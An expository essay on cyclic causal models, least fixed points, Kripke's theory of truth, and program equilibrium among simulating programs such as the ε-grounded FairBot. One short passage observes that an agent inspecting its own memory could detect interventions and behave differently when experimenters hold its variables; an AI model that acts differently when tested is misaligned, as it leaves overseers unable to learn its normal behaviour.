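A modeller can record the outcomes directly instead of deriving them from equations. In *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables*, Peters and Halpern (2021) observe that a structural model amounts to a function F that takes the exogenous values and an intervention and returns a set of outcomes. In their generalized models, F can be any such function, as long as the outcomes agree with the intervention. For example, if someone sets S to "copy", S must be at "copy" in every outcome. Peters and Halpern prove that every structural model has an equivalent generalized model, and *Reasoning About Causal Models With Infinitely Many Variables* (2021) builds on this result.

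One function for the switch returns the same outcomes as the equations: (1, 0) for "safe", both solutions for "copy" and the empty set for "defy". But a modeller who has watched two copying programs run and always seen both act can record (1, 1) as the only outcome of "copy". If the programs time out under "defy" and do nothing, the modeller can record (0, 0) as its outcome. The generalized model allows this even though (0, 0) does not satisfy the equations for "defy". "Copy" is then best, with a worth of 3.

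The drawback is that F contains only the predictions the modeller puts in. An intervention can leave S alone or put it at any of its three settings, and can leave each agent alone or force it to 0 or 1, which gives 4 · 3 · 3 = 36 interventions, counting the one that changes nothing. The structural equations determine the solutions for all 36, while a generalized model needs a separate entry for each.

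The entries for different interventions may also conflict. Suppose F returns only (1, 1) for "copy", but only (1, 0) for "copy" with A forced to 1. Forcing A to do what it would have done anyway would then change what B does. Models with unique solutions satisfy a principle that Halpern calls composition, which rules this out. Generalized models need not satisfy it unless the modeller adds it as a requirement. They are therefore useful for recording what happened in cases that someone has tried, or for describing systems whose behaviour no finite set of equations captures, but they do not explain why one solution occurred rather than another.

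### Copying slightly less than exactly

Sometimes a less drastic intervention avoids the problem. One kind is the shift–scale intervention, such as the fiscal reform in the household model, which multiplies the right-hand side of an equation by one number and adds another. A perfect intervention is the special case in which the multiplier is 0.

Saha and colleagues also allow scale factors above 1, as long as the largest one times κ is below 1, where κ is the factor by which the model's equations shrink distances. For their household model they use the bound κ ≤ 0.64, so the solution stays unique for any scale factor below about 1.56. This condition is stricter than necessary, because when the income equation alone is scaled, the model loses its unique solution only at a factor of exactly 5. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic systems with a single equilibrium do not satisfy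 their condition everywhere.

To apply this to the switch, let each action be any number from 0 to 1, interpreted as the agent's chance of acting. If the agents act independently given these chances, the expected worth is 2A + 2B − AB. Exact copying leaves distances unchanged, so κ = 1 and the condition fails. Now scale both equations by 0.9 and add a shift b between 0 and 0.1:

- Nearly copying: A = 0.9·B + b and B = 0.9·A + b
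- Nearly defying: A = 0.9·B + b and B = 0.9·(1 − A) + b

Both systems shrink distances by a factor of 0.9, so each has exactly one solution. When the agents nearly copy, the solution is A = B = 10b. With b = 0, neither agent acts and the worth is 0. With b = 0.05, each agent acts with probability 0.5 and the expected worth is 1.75. With b = 0.1, both agents always act and the worth is 3. When the agents nearly defy, both probabilities stay between 0.44 and 0.56 for every b, and the expected worth stays between 1.66 and 1.84.

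So the gentler intervention gives a stable answer for "defy", but for "copy" the answer depends on the shift, even close to exact copying. With a scale factor a just below 1 and a shift of (1 − a)·c, the solution is A = B = c, for any c from 0 to 1. The modeller can therefore approach exact copying while keeping the solution at any chosen value in that range.

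## Two programs that simulate each other without end

The equations for the copying agents in the switch example had two consistent joint actions as solutions and did not determine which would occur. If the agents are programs, and each runs the other's code to learn its action, the computation determines what happens. The simulations never end, so the programs reach neither solution.

One way to get cooperation in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, as Oesterheld (2018) explains in *Robust program equilibrium*, is to have the players submit programs that can read each other's source code. Moshe Tennenholtz proposed in 2004 that both players submit a program that cooperates if the opponent's program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. This program always halts, but it defects against any program whose text differs by a single character. A more tolerant program runs the opponent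 and does the same:

```
copier(opponent): return run(opponent, copier)
```

The call run(p, q) runs program p against program q, and copier has access to its own text by the recursion theorem. If both players submit copier, A's program runs B's, which runs A's, and so on. Each run can return only after the one inside it does, so none of them returns.

Let a and b be the outputs of the two programs, and let C and D stand for cooperating and defecting. The equations are a = b and b = a, as in the copy loop, and their solutions are (C, C) and (D, D).

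### Kleene's fixed-point theorem

Computer scientists treat "no output" as a value, written ⊥ and pronounced "bottom", so each output has three possible values: ⊥, C and D. *Lecture Notes on Denotational Semantics* (Fiore, 2022) orders such values by how much information they contain, an approach that Dana Scott began in the late 1960s. ⊥ lies below both C and D, written ⊥ ⊑ C and ⊥ ⊑ D, and neither C nor D lies below the other. The order does not reflect preference, and a player might well prefer a match that never ends to being exploited. For pairs, (a, b) ⊑ (a′, b′) if a ⊑ a′ and b ⊑ b′.

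A function f is monotone if x ⊑ y implies f(x) ⊑ f(y). More information in the input may then add to the output, but it never changes what f has already output. Fiore's notes propose the thesis that all computable functions are monotone. A program cannot in general determine whether a simulation that is still running will ever return. If the program acts before the simulation returns, it cannot undo the action afterwards.

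This leaves few options for a program that runs one simulation and uses only the value it returns. Of the 27 functions from {⊥, C, D} to itself, 11 are monotone. Nine of these map ⊥ to ⊥, so the program must wait for the simulation. The other two always return C or always return D, so the program ignores the simulation.

A function f is continuous if it is monotone and preserves limits, meaning that whenever x0 ⊑ x1 ⊑ x2 ⊑ … has the limit x, the values f(x0), f(x1), f(x2), … have the limit f(x). On a finite set, every increasing sequence eventually stops changing, so every monotone function is continuous.

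Kleene's fixed-point theorem concerns a continuous function F on an ordered set that has a least element ⊥ and a limit for every increasing sequence. The sequence ⊥, F(⊥), F(F(⊥)), … is then increasing, and its limit is the least fixed point of F, the one that lies below all the others. Fiore's notes credit the theorem to Tarski, but it usually carries the name of Stephen Kleene, who also proved the recursion theorem. The proof has three steps:

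1. ⊥ ⊑ F(⊥), because ⊥ lies below everything. Applying F to both sides gives F(⊥) ⊑ F(F(⊥)), and so on, so the sequence is increasing. Call its limit L.
2. By continuity, F(L) is the limit of F(⊥), F(F(⊥)), …. This is the same sequence without its first term, so F(L) = L.
3. If d is any fixed point, then ⊥ ⊑ d, so F(⊥) ⊑ F(d) = d, and so on. Every term lies below d, and therefore L does too.

For two programs, F applies both response functions to the current values of a and b. The nth term of the sequence gives the outputs determined by runs nested at most n deep. The prisoner's dilemma results here and below are applications of the theorem and do not come from Fiore's notes.

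| Programs | F(a, b) | Sequence from (⊥, ⊥) | All fixed points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copies, B copies | (b, a) | stays at (⊥, ⊥) | (⊥, ⊥), (C, C), (D, D) |
| A copies, B does the opposite of A | (b, not a) | stays at (⊥, ⊥) | (⊥, ⊥) |
| A copies, B always cooperates | (b, C) | (⊥, C), then (C, C) | (C, C) |
| A copies, B copies, under do(a = C) | (C, a) | (C, ⊥), then (C, C) | (C, C) |

"Not" swaps C and D and leaves ⊥ unchanged, as negation did earlier. The loop with a defiant program therefore has a solution after all, in which neither program halts.

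The last row assumes that the intervention also changes the copies of A that B runs, as happens when A's player submits a program that returns C and B receives the new text. If someone overrides only A's final move, B still runs A's old text and never returns a move, so the result is (C, ⊥). To represent this case, the model needs separate variables for A's move and the output of A's program.

If the least fixed point does not contain ⊥, it is the only fixed point, because any other would have to lie above it, and nothing lies above C or D. But a model restricted to C and D can have exactly one solution even when the least fixed point contains ⊥. Suppose both players submit a program that runs the opponent's program, ignores the result and then cooperates. As functions of C and D alone, the response functions are constant, so the structural model has no loop and its only solution is (C, C).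 When the programs run, however, each waits for the other to finish, so neither halts. A model that leaves out ⊥ can therefore be simple in the sense of Bongers and colleagues and still give the wrong prediction for programs that run each other.

The theorem also covers computations that need infinitely many stages. In Fiore's notes, a loop computes the factorial of X by multiplying a running product by X and then reducing X by 1, until X reaches 0. Here F improves a whole function from inputs to outputs, starting from ⊥, the function that is undefined everywhere. After n stages, the function is defined for every X below n, so only the limit covers every input.

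### Defecting when the simulation never halts

A player might try to improve the copier by making it defect if the simulation never halts. The modified copier is the function h with h(⊥) = D, h(C) = C and h(D) = D. This function is not monotone, because ⊥ ⊑ C but h(⊥) = D does not lie below h(C) = C.

No program can follow the rule in every case. For any program p, one can write an opponent that runs p and then cooperates. The improved copier would cooperate with this opponent if p halts and defect otherwise. It would therefore decide whether any given program halts, which no program can do. A program can still detect some endless simulations, for instance when a nested run has the same two texts and the same inputs as a run already in progress.

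Even with a device that could compute h, two such players would again need some way to choose between two solutions. The equations a = h(b) and b = h(a) have the solutions (C, C) and (D, D). Neither lies below the other, so there is no longer a least fixed point.

A step budget replaces the rule with one that a program can follow. The program runs its opponent for T steps and returns a default action if no answer has arrived. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) gives the example of checking whether a plan opens a safe within an hour by running it for an hour. The paper also proves that a checker cannot always do much better than running the plan. The proof uses a version of the defiant program, a plan that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of the verdict.

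When two identical copiers with budgets play each other, both time out, provided that simulating a step takes at least one step. If one copier finished simulating the other, its run would be longer than the other's, because it would also include steps of its own. But identical copiers have runs of the same length. Both therefore play the default, cooperating if it is C and defecting if it is D.

The two players may also choose different budgets. If A's budget is large enough to simulate B until B times out, B returns its default and A copies it, so the program with the smaller budget determines the outcome. If the budgets are too close for either program to finish simulating the other, both return their defaults. A program with default D then gets 3 against a program with default C, which gets 0. The budget ensures that both programs halt, but the players' choice of defaults now determines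 the outcome, which the simulation was supposed to do.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) analyses matches between programs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. Its evaluator receives a number called fuel, which limits how far it can follow nested simulations. A program plays an action if some amount of fuel is enough for the evaluator to return that action. More fuel never changes an action once the evaluator has returned it, so each program plays at most one action. Increasing the fuel is like moving along the sequence ⊥, F(⊥), F(F(⊥)), …. The fuel limit does not affect what the programs do. If the fuel runs out, the output is still undefined, whereas a program with a budget in its code acts when the budget runs out.

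### Intervening on a running program

The interventions so far have replaced an equation, but one can also intervene on a program's steps. Icard (2017), in *From Programs to Causal Models*, points out that structural equations describe a situation, whereas a program simulates it. Icard defines an intervention as turning a program into a new one that sets the chosen variables at the start and then runs the original instructions, skipping any change to those variables.

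The difference shows up in a story about two neighbours, Bea and Cam. Each wants to help Alf if Alf is in trouble, but not if the other is already helping. Each looks once to see whether the other is there, and then goes without looking again. All the variables in this program start at 0:

```
if trouble = 1 and cam_goes = 0 then bea_intends := 1
if trouble = 1 and bea_goes = 0 then cam_intends := 1
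bea_goes := bea_intends
cam_goes := cam_intends
```

Under do(trouble = 1), both neighbours go. Under do(trouble = 1, bea_goes = 1), Cam sees Bea helping and stays at home. This violates the principle of composition, which says that setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else. Icard notes that every existing account of counterfactuals, including those based on equations and on closest worlds, implies this principle.

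Equations for what the neighbours want would make each go exactly when the other does not. These equations have two solutions, and only one neighbour goes in each. The program's outcome is neither of them, because each neighbour acts on information that is out of date by the time they arrive. Labelling each variable with a time would restore composition, but Ibeling and Icard (2018) reply in *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models* that requiring such labels is too strict, especially for a model whose inner workings are unknown.

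Ibeling and Icard use Halpern's notation for counterfactuals but define it in terms of runs instead of solutions. A program that makes arbitrary choices can have several runs under the same intervention α. The statement [α]β is true if β holds at the end of every halting run, and its dual ⟨α⟩β is true if β holds at the end of at least one. If no run halts, [α]β is true for every β, just as every statement was true of the "defy" setting under Halpern's rule.

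| Principle | Programs for which it holds |
|---|---|
| [α]α: the intervention succeeds | all |
| ⟨α⟩β → [α]β: what can result must result | deterministic programs, even if they may run forever |
| [α]β → ⟨α⟩β: what must result can result | programs that always halt |
| [α](β and γ) → [α and β]γ: composition | not guaranteed, even for deterministic programs that always halt |

Two copiers violate the third principle. With no intervention they have no halting run, so "a would be C" and "a would be D" are both vacuously true, although neither action can result. They also violate composition, but in a different way from Bea and Cam. With no intervention, "a would be C and b would be D" is also vacuously true, but under do(a = C) the second program halts and returns C, not D.

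Whether ⟨α⟩β is true of a given program is undecidable whenever α and β are compatible, because a procedure that decided it could also decide which programs halt. Whether a set of counterfactual statements is consistent, meaning that some program makes them all true, is decidable. Ibeling and Icard prove that this problem is NP-complete, so it is no harder than the same problem for propositional logic.

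The proof builds a program that detects interventions. It tries to flip each of its variables, checks whether the value has changed, and then flips it back. A variable that does not change must be under an intervention. Once the program has identified the fixed variables, it produces whatever outcome the statements require, including looping forever.

An equation receives only the values of its inputs, so it cannot respond to the reason an input has its value. An agent that can inspect its own memory could, and so it might behave differently when someone holds one of its variables at the value it already had. An experimenter who intervenes on such an agent may learn nothing about how it normally behaves.

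### Least solutions for truth and for arguments

Kripke's *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975) applies the idea of a least fixed point to the word "true". At the start, the word is undefined for every sentence. "Snow is white" does not contain it, so it gets a truth value at once. At the next stage, "'Snow is white' is true" gets one, and so on. Kripke mainly uses Kleene's monotone rules for combining sentences. For example, "P or Q" is true as soon as P is true, even if Q never gets a value. A program can likewise alternate between two simulations and answer as soon as either returns the required result.

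Kripke calls a sentence grounded if it has a truth value in the least fixed point, and paradoxical if it has none in any fixed point. Many sentences are neither. Kripke mentions two sentences that each say the other is true, and their equations are the same as those of the two copiers. Each of the program pairs above has a similar counterpart in a pair of sentences, though Kripke does not make this comparison.

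| Programs | Least fixed point | Other fixed points | Similar sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copier and an unconditional cooperator | (C, C) | none | "'Snow is white' is true" |
| Two copiers | (⊥, ⊥) | (C, C), (D, D) | "This sentence is true" |
| Two programs that simulate, ignore the result and cooperate | (⊥, ⊥) | (C, C) | "Either this sentence or its negation is true" |
| A copier and a defiant program | (⊥, ⊥) | none | "This sentence is false" |

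In the third row, no fixed point conflicts with (C, C), just as no fixed point makes the sentence false. Kripke is especially interested in fixed points that assign such values, because they go beyond the least fixed point without making an arbitrary choice. Someone reasoning about the programs from outside could likewise conclude that if they act at all, they cooperate, but the programs never act.

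Kripke's construction also goes beyond what programs can compute. One example uses the endless list that begins "snow is white", "'snow is white' is true", and continues in the same way. The claim that every sentence on the list is true gets its value only after all the finite stages, so the limit of those stages is not yet a fixed point and the process has to continue beyond it. This can happen because the function that takes one stage to the next is monotone but not continuous.

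Kripke's theory of truth has a limitation that resembles the problem with "defect if the simulation never halts". "This sentence is false" never becomes true at any stage, so we can correctly say that it is not true. The language itself cannot express this, because "true" remains undefined for that sentence. One can "close off" the word by making it false of everything that the process left undecided, but it then describes truth in the old language, not the new one. Kripke admits that the "ghost of the Tarski hierarchy", a series of languages that can each define truth only for the one below, remains. Similarly, a supervisor could prove that two copiers will never halt and record both as defecting, but it would then be a third program, which the copiers' code does not take into account. *On Languages That Contain Their Own Ungroundedness Predicate* (Wintein 2011) identifies circumstances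 in which a language can include a word that is true of exactly its ungrounded sentences.

Theories of argument also use three values, and they let a researcher choose a solution other than the least one. *Beyond But-for Test* (Liu, Shao and Liao, 2026) uses abstract argumentation, which represents only which arguments attack which others. An argument is "in" if all its attackers are "out", "out" if at least one attacker is "in", and "undecided" otherwise. These rules give one equation per argument, and an intervention replaces an argument's equation with a constant label. The solutions are the theory's complete labellings, and the grounded labelling is the solution that accepts the fewest arguments. The rules are monotone if "undecided" is treated as ⊥, so one can compute the grounded labelling by starting with every argument undecided.

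One of their examples has four arguments. Argument p attacks q, q and r attack each other, and q attacks s. Nothing attacks p, so p is in, q is out, and r and s are in. This is the only solution. Under do(p = out), q and r are left attacking each other, and there are three solutions:

- r and s are in, and q is out.
- q is in, and r and s are out.
- q, r and s are undecided.

The grounded labelling leaves all three undecided. Liu and colleagues, like Halpern, distinguish what holds in every solution from what holds in at least one. Whether s was accepted because p was depends on which solutions count. If s must lose its acceptance in every solution once p is out, the answer is no. If one solution is enough, or if only the grounded labelling counts, the answer is yes.

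Interventions on argumentation frameworks can also set an argument to "undecided", which corresponds to removing all attacks on it and making it attack itself. The equivalent for programs is do(a = ⊥), which replaces A's code with an endless loop. Someone labelling arguments can choose any complete labelling, but running two programs can only produce the least fixed point.

### What an undefined output is worth

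The least fixed point always exists, so using it avoids the problem of loops with no solution and the need to choose among several. But it may not help an agent decide anything, because comparing programs by expected utility requires a payoff for each outcome, and the prisoner's dilemma does not specify one for ⊥.

One response is to restrict the programs. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) defines a class of programs that halt against each other with probability 1, and still do so if any player switches to another program that halts on the same inputs. The second requirement excludes programs that punish a wrong move by looping forever, since nobody has specified how much that would harm the other player. However, the restriction applies to combinations of programs, so a player cannot check it for one program alone. For example, a program that simulates its opponent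 and copies its move halts against every program that answers without simulating, but not against another copier.

Alternatively, the organiser of the game can specify a payoff u that each player gets if neither program halts. The table gives the row player's payoff for three programs.

| | Opponent always cooperates | Opponent always defects | Opponent copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2 | 0 | 2 |
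| Always defect | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy | 2 | 1 | u |

Two copiers are in equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by switching to another of these programs, only if u is at least 2. If the organiser counts a timeout as defection, then u = 1, and a player facing a copier does better by always cooperating. The other player then does better by defecting. So the value of ⊥ affects which programs are worth submitting, and the rules of the game have to set it because fixed-point theory does not determine it.

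A player might instead treat ⊥ as an unknown action and consider every way of filling it in. Kripke discusses a similar method, due to Bas van Fraassen, that counts a sentence as true if it is true however the gaps are filled. For two copiers, filling the gaps independently gives payoffs from 0 to 3, and allowing only consistent solutions gives 1 or 2. These payoffs make sense if the programs will eventually act and the player does not know how, but two copiers never act, so none of these outcomes can occur.

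A program that makes random choices may halt on some sequences of coin flips and not on others. In Icard's treatment of such programs, the probabilities of the outcomes can add up to less than 1. One example is a race in which a tortoise advances one place per step while a hare, with probability 1/4, jumps between one and seven places. The hare also averages one place per step, and catches up with probability 1. If the tortoise is even slightly faster, the hare has a positive probability of never catching up, although the two programs are almost indistinguishable in practice. Icard therefore favours allowing programs that may not halt. Ibeling's *Causal Modeling with Probabilistic Simulation Models* (2018) extends the logic of counterfactuals to programs with random choices.

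An agent still has to decide how to treat the probability that a run never halts. Rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 ignores the runs that never halt. A program that earns 3 with probability 0.01 and otherwise hangs would then be valued at 3, more than mutual cooperation. The same error gave the lottery ticket a winning probability of 1 under the rule of Ferradini and colleagues. An agent that doesn't rescale needs a value for hanging, unless its programs halt with probability 1. Simulating programs can achieve this if each has a small chance of answering without simulating.

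## Two programs whose mutual simulation stops at random

Two programs that simulate each other and copy the result never return a move, because nothing in their code ends the chain of simulations. If each program has a small chance of answering without simulating, the chain ends, and mutual cooperation can become stable between players who care only about their own payoffs.

### Program equilibrium

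*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) defines the programs that players submit as a program equilibrium if no player could get a higher expected payoff by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs. This is the ordinary Nash equilibrium, applied to a game whose moves are programs.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two programs that always defect are in equilibrium. So are two copies of the program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, because a player who submits any other program faces defection and gets at most 1 instead of 2. Tennenholtz extends this result to all games with finitely many actions. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff the other players can hold that player to when the player responds as well as possible. If the players can produce a set of payoffs by choosing their actions independently, possibly at random, and each player gets at least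 their threat point, then some program equilibrium has those payoffs. The programs in the proof contain the agreed strategies and punish any player whose program has a different text.

The threat point in the prisoner's dilemma is 1. If one player always cooperates and the other cooperates half the time, they get 1 and 2.5 respectively. Neither gets less than the threat point, so this unequal outcome is also a program equilibrium. The theorem shows that cooperation can be stable, but not that the players will reach it or share the gains equally.

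Tennenholtz's programs always halt, because the language has no loops and comparing two texts requires no simulation. But the players have to agree on the exact text in advance.

### A copier that sometimes cooperates without looking

Oesterheld proposed a program that avoids this requirement, the ε-grounded FairBot, where ε is a small probability:

```
fairbot(opponent):
    with probability ε: return C
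    otherwise: return run(opponent, fairbot)
```

When two copies play, A's program runs B's, which runs A's, and so on, until one run takes the first branch and cooperates. Each run above it copies this move in turn, so the program that started the chain cooperates too.

The chain ends with probability 1. Each run has probability ε of being the last, so the probability of more than n runs is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which tends to 0 as n grows. The average number of runs is 1/ε. At ε = 0.05, each player's program takes 20 runs on average, counting its own, and takes more than 100 about 0.6 per cent of the time. One grounded program is enough to end the chain, so FairBot also halts against a plain copier.

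Most of this computation only passes a move from one run to the next. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Filan objects that the computation seems wasteful. Oesterheld replies that a compiler able to recognise the two programs could draw the length of the chain at random instead of running it. For two FairBots it could skip even that, because they always cooperate.

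Oesterheld compares FairBot to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then repeats the opponent's last move. The random branch corresponds to the first round, and each simulation to looking back one round. Any repeated-game strategy that depends only on the opponent's last action can be turned into a program this way, and the program is exactly as exploitable as the strategy.

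### When cooperation is an equilibrium

Suppose that B submits FairBot and A submits some program that cooperates against it with probability q. B's program cooperates with probability r = ε + (1 − ε)q, because its second branch copies a fresh run of A's program. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 2, 0, 3 and 1, a player who cooperates with probability q against an opponent who cooperates with probability r gets 1 + 2r − q. Substituting for r, A gets

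1 + 2ε + q(1 − 2ε).

If ε is below 1/2, A's payoff increases with q, so A does best by always cooperating and gets 2, the same as it would get by playing FairBot. If ε is above 1/2, A does best by always defecting. Two FairBots are therefore in equilibrium exactly when ε ≤ 1/2. At ε = 0.05, a player who switches to unconditional defection gets 1.1 instead of 2, and the other player gets 0.95.

More generally, if the opponent's cooperation is worth b to a player and the player's own cooperation costs c, the condition is ε ≤ 1 − c/b. Here b = 2 and c = 1. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, so b = 3, c = 1 and the bound is 2/3.

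The argument holds only if A's real move comes from the same program that B's program simulates. If A's player submits FairBot and someone changes only its final move to defection, B still cooperates and A gets 3.

Let p and r be the probabilities that the two FairBots cooperate. The structural equations are p = ε + (1 − ε)r and r = ε + (1 − ε)p. If ε > 0, their only solution is p = r = 1, whereas any p = r would be a solution if ε were 0. The FairBots are the nearly copying agents of the switch example, with a scale factor of 1 − ε and a shift of ε. The intervention do(p = 0), which replaces A's program with one that always defects, gives r = ε.

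FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, earning 2 when it could earn 3 by defecting. Oesterheld tells Filan that this is hard to fix in a principled way. A program would need to find out whether its opponent would still cooperate if the program itself defected, which is a counterfactual about its own output whose condition may be false. A program can also have a reason to cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. The opposing player might choose at random between an unconditional cooperator, a program that cooperates only with those that cooperate with the unconditional cooperator, and further programs built in the same way. A program facing the unconditional cooperator may then be inside a simulation that one of the others is running to test it.

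### What happens as ε goes to 0

Random stopping also gives a way to choose a solution to any self-referential equation. Suppose a program returns a default action d with probability ε, and otherwise runs itself and applies a response function f to the result. If the chain contains n simulations, the output is f applied n times to d. One can solve for the output's probabilities and then let ε go to 0. The calculations below are not from the papers.

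If the program copies the output of the program it simulates, its output is d for every ε. Any probability of cooperating satisfies the equation p = p, and the default d determines which one results.

If the program does the opposite of its simulation and cooperates by default, then p = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − p), which gives

p = 1/(2 − ε).

This is about 0.513 at ε = 0.05. If the program defects by default, the result is (1 − ε)/(2 − ε), or about 0.487. Both approach 1/2, the only solution of p = 1 − p, as ε approaches 0. The solution is a probability, and any individual run that launches a simulation still does the opposite of what the simulation did.

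If the simulations stop at a fixed depth instead, there is no such limit as the depth grows. A defiant program that cooperates by default cooperates if the number of simulations is even and defects if it is odd. A random depth averages over the two cases, and 1/(2 − ε) is the probability that the depth is even.

For any response function f on finitely many actions and any default action d, the sequence d, f(d), f(f(d)), … eventually repeats. As ε goes to 0, the probability of each action tends to its share of the repeating part. If the sequence reaches a fixed point of f, the limit is that fixed point. But f may have a fixed point that the sequence never reaches. Suppose defiance swaps cooperating and defecting but leaves a third, neutral action unchanged. If the default is neutral, the limit is the neutral action, but if the default is to cooperate, the limit is still an even split between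 cooperating and defecting.

The limit can also depend on how the stopping probabilities shrink. Let A and B both copy, with A cooperating by default with probability ε_A and B defecting by default with probability ε_B. Then A cooperates with probability

ε_A / (ε_A + ε_B − ε_A·ε_B).

If the stopping probabilities ε_A and ε_B are both 0.05, A cooperates with probability 0.513 and B with probability 0.487. If ε_A stays three times as large as ε_B while both go to 0, each program's probability of cooperating approaches 3/4. The program that stops more often has more influence on the outcome. The two real runs use separate random draws, so when each program cooperates with probability 1/2, they choose the same action only half the time.

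In the switch example, with settings "copy" and "defy", each agent under "defy" acts with probability 1/2 in the limit, and the expected worth is 1.75. This equals the average over the endless cycle that results when the agents keep revising their actions. Under "copy", the worth is 3 if both agents act by default, 0 if both do nothing by default, and 1.75 if their defaults differ and their stopping probabilities are equal.

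### Revision sequences and deliberation

The sequence d, f(d), f(f(d)), … also appears in Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap's philosophical theory of circular definitions, including the definition of truth. The theory treats a definition as a rule for revising a hypothesis. One starts with any hypothesis and applies the rule repeatedly. A claim gets a definite verdict if every starting hypothesis eventually leads to the same answer. A fixed-depth simulation computes one term of such a sequence, with the default as the starting hypothesis.

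| Response to the simulated move | Depth n, default C | Random depth, ε → 0, default C | Revision from every start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | D for every n ≥ 1 | D | D |
| Copy | C | C | stays at the starting guess, so no verdict |
| Do the opposite | C if n is even, D if odd | C with probability 1/2 | never settles, so no verdict |

Revision theory distinguishes the last two rows by how they fail. Random stopping gives an answer in both, but it requires choosing a default. Revision theory avoids that choice by trying every default.

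André Chapuis applied revision sequences to rational decision in games, where the definition of a rational choice is circular because it depends on what is rational for the other players. A sequence starts with a guess about which choices are rational, then repeatedly replaces each choice with the best reply to the others. In the prisoner's dilemma, every initial guess leads to mutual defection, since defecting is the best reply to either move. If two drivers have to choose the same side of the road, revision doesn't change a guess that both keep left or a guess that both keep right.

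Brian Skyrms and Frank Arntzenius instead model deliberation as a gradual change in an agent's probabilities for its own acts. Suppose an accurate predictor has already predicted whether an agent will cooperate or defect, and the agent earns a dollar by doing the opposite of the prediction. An agent that expects to cooperate with probability 0.8 thinks the predictor probably predicted cooperation, so defecting looks better. The agent lowers this probability, and with small enough adjustments it settles at 1/2. If the agent switched entirely to the better-looking act each time, it would alternate forever, like a revision sequence.

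If the agent earns the dollar by matching the prediction, deliberation raises any probability above 1/2 to 1 and lowers any below it to 0, because the agent compares payoffs. A grounded copier makes no such comparison, so if its default is to cooperate with probability 0.6, it cooperates with probability 0.6. The agent that settles at 1/2 is indifferent between the two acts, so deliberation gives it a probability for each act but no reason to prefer either.

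### Programs that need more than one simulation

One simulation gives a program one sample of the opponent's behaviour, which is sometimes too little. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* gives a trust game as an example. Player 1 can keep 3 dollars or send them to player 2. If player 1 sends the money, it doubles, and player 2 can keep all 6 dollars or return 4. Both players gain if player 1 sends the money and player 2 returns 4.

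Suppose player 1's program sends the money only if a single simulation of player 2's program is fair. If player 2's program is fair with probability q, player 2 expects q(6 − 4q), which is highest at q = 0.75, where it is 2.25. Always being fair gives only 2, so player 2 has a reason to cheat a quarter of the time. If player 1's program instead runs two independent simulations and requires both to be fair, player 2 expects q²(6 − 4q), which is highest at q = 1, so player 2 no longer has a reason to cheat.

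This works because player 2's program runs no simulations of its own. If every program launches two simulations with probability 1 − ε, each of those may launch two more. Let h(t) be the probability that the whole tree has depth at most t. Then h(0) = ε and

h(t) = ε + (1 − ε)·h(t − 1)².

These values rise to the smallest solution of h = ε + (1 − ε)h², where h is squared because both branches have to finish. The solutions are 1 and ε/(1 − ε), and the second is less than 1 whenever ε < 1/2. A program of this kind therefore halts with probability 1 only if ε is at least 1/2. At ε = 0.05 it halts about 5 per cent of the time.

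Even at ε = 1/2 the average number of runs is infinite, and above 1/2 it is 1/(2ε − 1). *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* proves more generally that if each program launches more than one simulation on average, the programs have a positive probability of never halting. If they launch k simulations together, ε must therefore be at least 1 − 1/k for them to halt with probability 1.

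Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma submit a program that cooperates with probability ε, and otherwise runs the opponent twice and cooperates only if both runs do. These programs halt with probability 1 only if ε ≥ 1/2. A deviator who cooperates with probability q gets 1 + 2ε + 2(1 − ε)q² − q, so the programs are in equilibrium only if ε ≤ 1/2. Only ε = 1/2 satisfies both conditions, and the average running time is then infinite.

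A program can sometimes run only one simulation by choosing at random which other program to simulate. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that this method sustains cooperation in a three-player prisoner's dilemma if ε ≤ 1/3. The method fails in a game where player 1 has to punish whichever of the two other players defected first. A simulation may show player 2 defecting only because player 2's own simulation showed player 3 defecting, so player 1 cannot tell whom to punish.

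### Choosing the depth in advance

In the paper's solution, each program sets its depth before it simulates anything. It receives a sequence of random numbers as input, and its depth T is how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If T = 0, the program acts at once. Otherwise it simulates all the programs, including itself, and removes numbers from the start of the sequence it passes to them. The simulated programs therefore have a smaller T, so the tree of simulations has depth at most T, and the program halts with probability 1 for any ε above 0.

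The tree can still be enormous, but most of its branches repeat the same calculation. With three players and ε = 0.05, the average depth is 19. At that depth, a program that recomputes every branch needs 4¹⁹ runs, about 275 billion, while one that stores its results needs only 57 distinct simulations. The paper proves that storing results makes the average running time polynomial in 1/ε.

If the players' programs share one random sequence, they can sustain almost all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's theorem, and also payoffs that require the players to coordinate their random choices, provided each player gets strictly more than the threat point. Without shared randomness, they cannot sustain all of these payoffs. In the paper's counterexample, three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects can get 14 and leave a cooperating pirate with nothing, but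 if two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does.

Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4, using the same random number at every depth. Each of the other programs' simulations then shows defection about 3/4 of the time, but not always on the same occasions. A single lawyer has no effect on a defector, so the punishment often fails. The defecting pirate still gets 10.75 on average if the others respond with lawyers and about 10.66 if they respond by defecting. Both are more than 10, so cooperation is not an equilibrium. The paper extends this result to all programs that learn about one another only by simulation, as long as they do not punish by refusing to halt.

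*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) avoids the branching by running all the agents together. A device simulates the whole interaction and shows it to the agents before they act. If the simulated agents have no such device, the real agents know they are real, because only they have seen a simulation. Their actions can no longer influence anyone, so in the prisoner's dilemma they defect.

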